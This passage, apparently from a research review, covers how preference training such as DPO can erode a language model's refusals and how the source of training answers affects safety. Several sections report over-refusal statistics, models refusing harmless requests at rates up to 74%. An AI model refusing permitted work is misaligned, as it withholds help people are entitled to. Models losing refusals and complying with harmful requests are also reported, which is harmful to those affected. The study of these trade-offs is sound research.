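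A small change in style can produce such a low loss. Suppose β is 0.1, as in this study, and both answers have 100 tokens. If each token of the preferred answer becomes 26% more likely and each token of the rejected one 21% less likely, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01. A model can achieve this by writing more like GPT-4o, without becoming more likely to refuse.

The safest models were trained on pairs of answers that the classifier could separate with moderate ease. Models trained on pairs it could barely separate were less safe, perhaps because such pairs contain little information about safety.

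The researchers also tried to identify the cue the models had learned. On one set of mixed pairs, the attack success rate was 51%. It fell to 49% when they matched the average length of the preferred and rejected answers, rose to 60% when they removed formatting marks, and was 53% when they kept only pairs whose two answers were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these factors was the main cause, so the cue remains unknown, and the evidence for the explanation is the link between separability and safety.

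### When both answers lose probability

An earlier paper, *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), found that training on pairs whose answers are too similar can make a model less safe than it was before. DPO often makes both answers in a pair less likely, as Tang's experiments also showed, so other answers must become more likely. Razin and colleagues call the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement", and they studied which answers become more likely when it happens.

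In one test, researchers trained OLMo, a 1-billion-parameter model, on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. The preferred answer was "No" and the rejected one was "Never". Averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose most.

For example, a model might have three possible answers to a harmful request: a polite refusal, a blunt refusal and the help requested. It trains on one pair, with the polite refusal ranked above the blunt one. Both answers refuse, so training strengthens friendly wording, the feature that distinguishes them. Suppose training multiplies each answer's probability by e²ᶠ, where f is how friendly the answer sounds, and then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1.

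| Answer | Friendliness f | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (preferred) | 1 | 60% | 43% |
| Blunt refusal (rejected) | 0 | 30% | 3% |
| Help with the harmful request (not in the pair) | 2 | 10% | 54% |

Before training, the polite refusal was twice as likely as the blunt one. It is now about 15 times as likely, so the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.60 at β = 0.1. But refusals overall have fallen from 90% to 46% of answers, and most of the probability they lost has gone to the unsafe answer, which sounds friendlier than either refusal.

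Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for one-token answers. Training moves the model along the difference between its internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers. What the two share cancels out, and the answers that align best with the remaining difference gain most.

The researchers then trained two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt. A judge model ranked refusals above other answers, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out test prompts. Training aimed only at refusal, so the falls weren't the result of a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness.

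The model wrote both answers in each of these pairs, so training a model on its own answers doesn't guarantee that it becomes safer. Wang and colleagues' models also did well on pairs they had written themselves, but a reward model had picked the best and worst of several answers for each pair, and those two were probably less alike.

To find the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues use a similarity score:

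CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the network's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also raised them, but beyond that they fell again. Training on human-labelled answers from a range of other models also avoided the fall. In this experiment, training on other models' answers was therefore safer than training on the model's own unfiltered answers.

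Later work has mostly tried to fix the training method. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms that when both answers in a pair become less likely, probability moves to responses outside the dataset. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes a new loss, SquaredPO, which reduced displacement in experiments while matching DPO on standard benchmarks. The paper gives a condition that a loss must meet to prevent displacement, but doesn't prove that meeting it is enough. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies attribute displacement to pairs of similar answers, though they measure similarity differently. It uses a separate method for pairs whose answers are nearly equal.

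### Safe answers that the model never writes

A model's own answers are useful only if some of them are safe. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of request once in 1,000 attempts. If it writes five answers to each of 10,000 such requests, only about 50 of the 50,000 answers will be refusals. For nearly every request, all five answers will be harmful, and a reward model can only choose the least harmful one.

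Filtering can make this shortage worse. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues tested a procedure that samples five answers to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if all five are safe. A prompt that the model answers safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance of staying in the data, while one that it answers safely 20% of the time has a 0.03% chance. The model therefore trains mainly on requests it already handles well. For Qwen3-8B, the average of three harmful-answer rates and one needless-refusal rate rose from 19.6% to 21.3% after this training.

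Lee and colleagues' own method instructs the model to refuse, stating that the request is harmful. The model writes its reasoning and a refusal, a second model removes unsafe answers, and the original model trains on the rest without the instruction. This lowered the same average to 4.5%. The method assumes that the model can already recognise harm, and the researchers acknowledge that a model without earlier safety training may not be able to.

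Even with such an instruction, a model may fail to produce a usable refusal for some requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used this approach to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. One attempt per prompt produced no acceptable refusal for 19.9% of about 40,000 prompts, and dropping those prompts might have removed the hardest cases. Up to four rounds of retries with stronger instructions reduced that share to 0.2%, so the model was able to produce most of the missing refusals.

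If the model can't write a refusal under any instruction, a person or another model has to supply one. Training on that refusal y as a demonstration minimises −log π(y|x), where x is the prompt. This loss is 6.9 when the refusal's probability is 0.001 and 0.69 when it is 0.5. It can fall only if the refusal becomes more likely, whereas DPO's loss can fall while the preferred and rejected answers both stay very unlikely.

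*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports such a failure in a small Brazilian Portuguese model that complied with harmful requests. The developers tried DPO three times, twice on pairs from other sources and once on the model's own, but none changed this behaviour, so they switched to safety demonstrations. They warn that DPO can reach excellent accuracy in training without changing what the model writes, particularly when the model strongly favours complying and there are few pairs.

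Demonstrations and comparisons may teach different parts of the task. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), which covers Hausa, a model trained on demonstrations learned to refuse fluently, and raters scored up to 45% of its responses to harmful requests as medium or high in quality. Adding DPO, which trains on comparisons, cut refusals of harmless requests to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful one. But raters then scored 94–95% of its refusals as low in quality, about the same as before any training.

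### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would pass any test that uses only harmful requests, so studies also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on both harmful and harmless requests for three sources of training answers, using five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the averages over the five models.

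| Answers used in training | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3 |
| Written by a 70-billion-parameter model | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8 |
| Model's own, written before training | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8 |
| Model's own, written during training | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9 |

The third row uses Lee and colleagues' method. In the last row, the current model generates an answer, and a frozen copy of the original model computes the probability of each token in that answer when given a safety instruction. Training then moves the current model's probabilities towards the copy's. The two differ most in the first ten or so tokens, where the model starts either to refuse or to comply, so training has the most effect there. This method also changes the loss, so the improvement over the third row may not come entirely from training on the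 current model's own answers.

Both kinds of training on the model's own answers greatly reduced harm but increased over-refusal. Training on new answers wasn't always better than training on answers written before training. On one model, it raised over-refusal to 11.9%, compared with 4.6%. Attacks designed to get around refusals had a lower average success rate after training on new answers in 13 of 20 comparisons. Training on new answers did worse on three of the five models against an attacker that kept adapting its requests.

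Training on another model's answers can also make a model safer than training on its own. Lee and colleagues tested training the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model on 1,000 carefully selected answers written with a larger model. Averaged over three tests, the model then gave harmful answers 14% of the time, compared with 25% after training on its own answers. But its over-refusal rate was 12.0% instead of 1.6%, and its reasoning score was three points lower.

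The source of the answers to harmless requests also matters. López-Ávila and colleagues found that training on political refusals alone cut unsafe answers on broader tests from 26.3% to 0.14% but raised over-refusal from 2% to 74%. Adding another model's answers to harmless requests reduced over-refusal. When Qwen3-8B's own answers to nearly the same requests replaced those answers, over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe answers increased modestly. A second model had checked Qwen3-8B's answers but not the ones they replaced, so the checking may account for some of the difference.

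A model trained with a teacher that refuses too much doesn't necessarily learn to do the same. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions to guide a model's own responses, and the trained model didn't over-refuse. *PolicyAlign* (2026) also trains a model on its own behaviour, guided by a written safety policy, and reports fewer needless refusals than other training methods. Off-policy samples, which are older or come from outside the model, can still help. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), one model learns to write harmful requests while another learns to respond safely, and including off-policy samples made training much more stable than purely on-policy learning.

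### Keeping earlier safety training

Later training for another purpose can undo a model's refusals. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then measured the change in their average score on other tasks. Two of these tasks tested safety, but the researchers don't report those scores separately, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusals.

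When Llama-3.1-8B was trained to imitate correct answers by a 70-billion-parameter model, its average on the other tasks fell by 28 to 39 points. When it was trained by reinforcement learning on answers it had just written, the average fell by 3.4 points after the instruction training and rose slightly after the other two. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, and a simpler reinforcement learning method also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than imitation did. The researchers conclude that training on the model's current answers, rather than these details of the algorithm, protected those abilities. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) likewise reports that models keep their safety guardrails under reinforcement learning when a program can check the answers.

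Training a model on answers it wrote before training protected its performance on other tasks much less than training it on answers written during training. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after learning knowledge questions from its own stored answers, compared with 28.9 points after learning from a larger model's answers and 0.3 after reinforcement learning. Two Qwen models avoided most of the loss when they wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, so developers may not need fresh answers for every update.

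Chen and colleagues used a simple simulation to explain the difference. The model's behaviour had two peaks, the first for its old abilities and the second for training to move to a new task. Imitating outside answers took probability from the first peak to cover the new task, while learning from the model's own samples mostly shifted the second peak and left the first unchanged. But when the new task was further from what the model already did, learning from its own samples also began to damage the old abilities.
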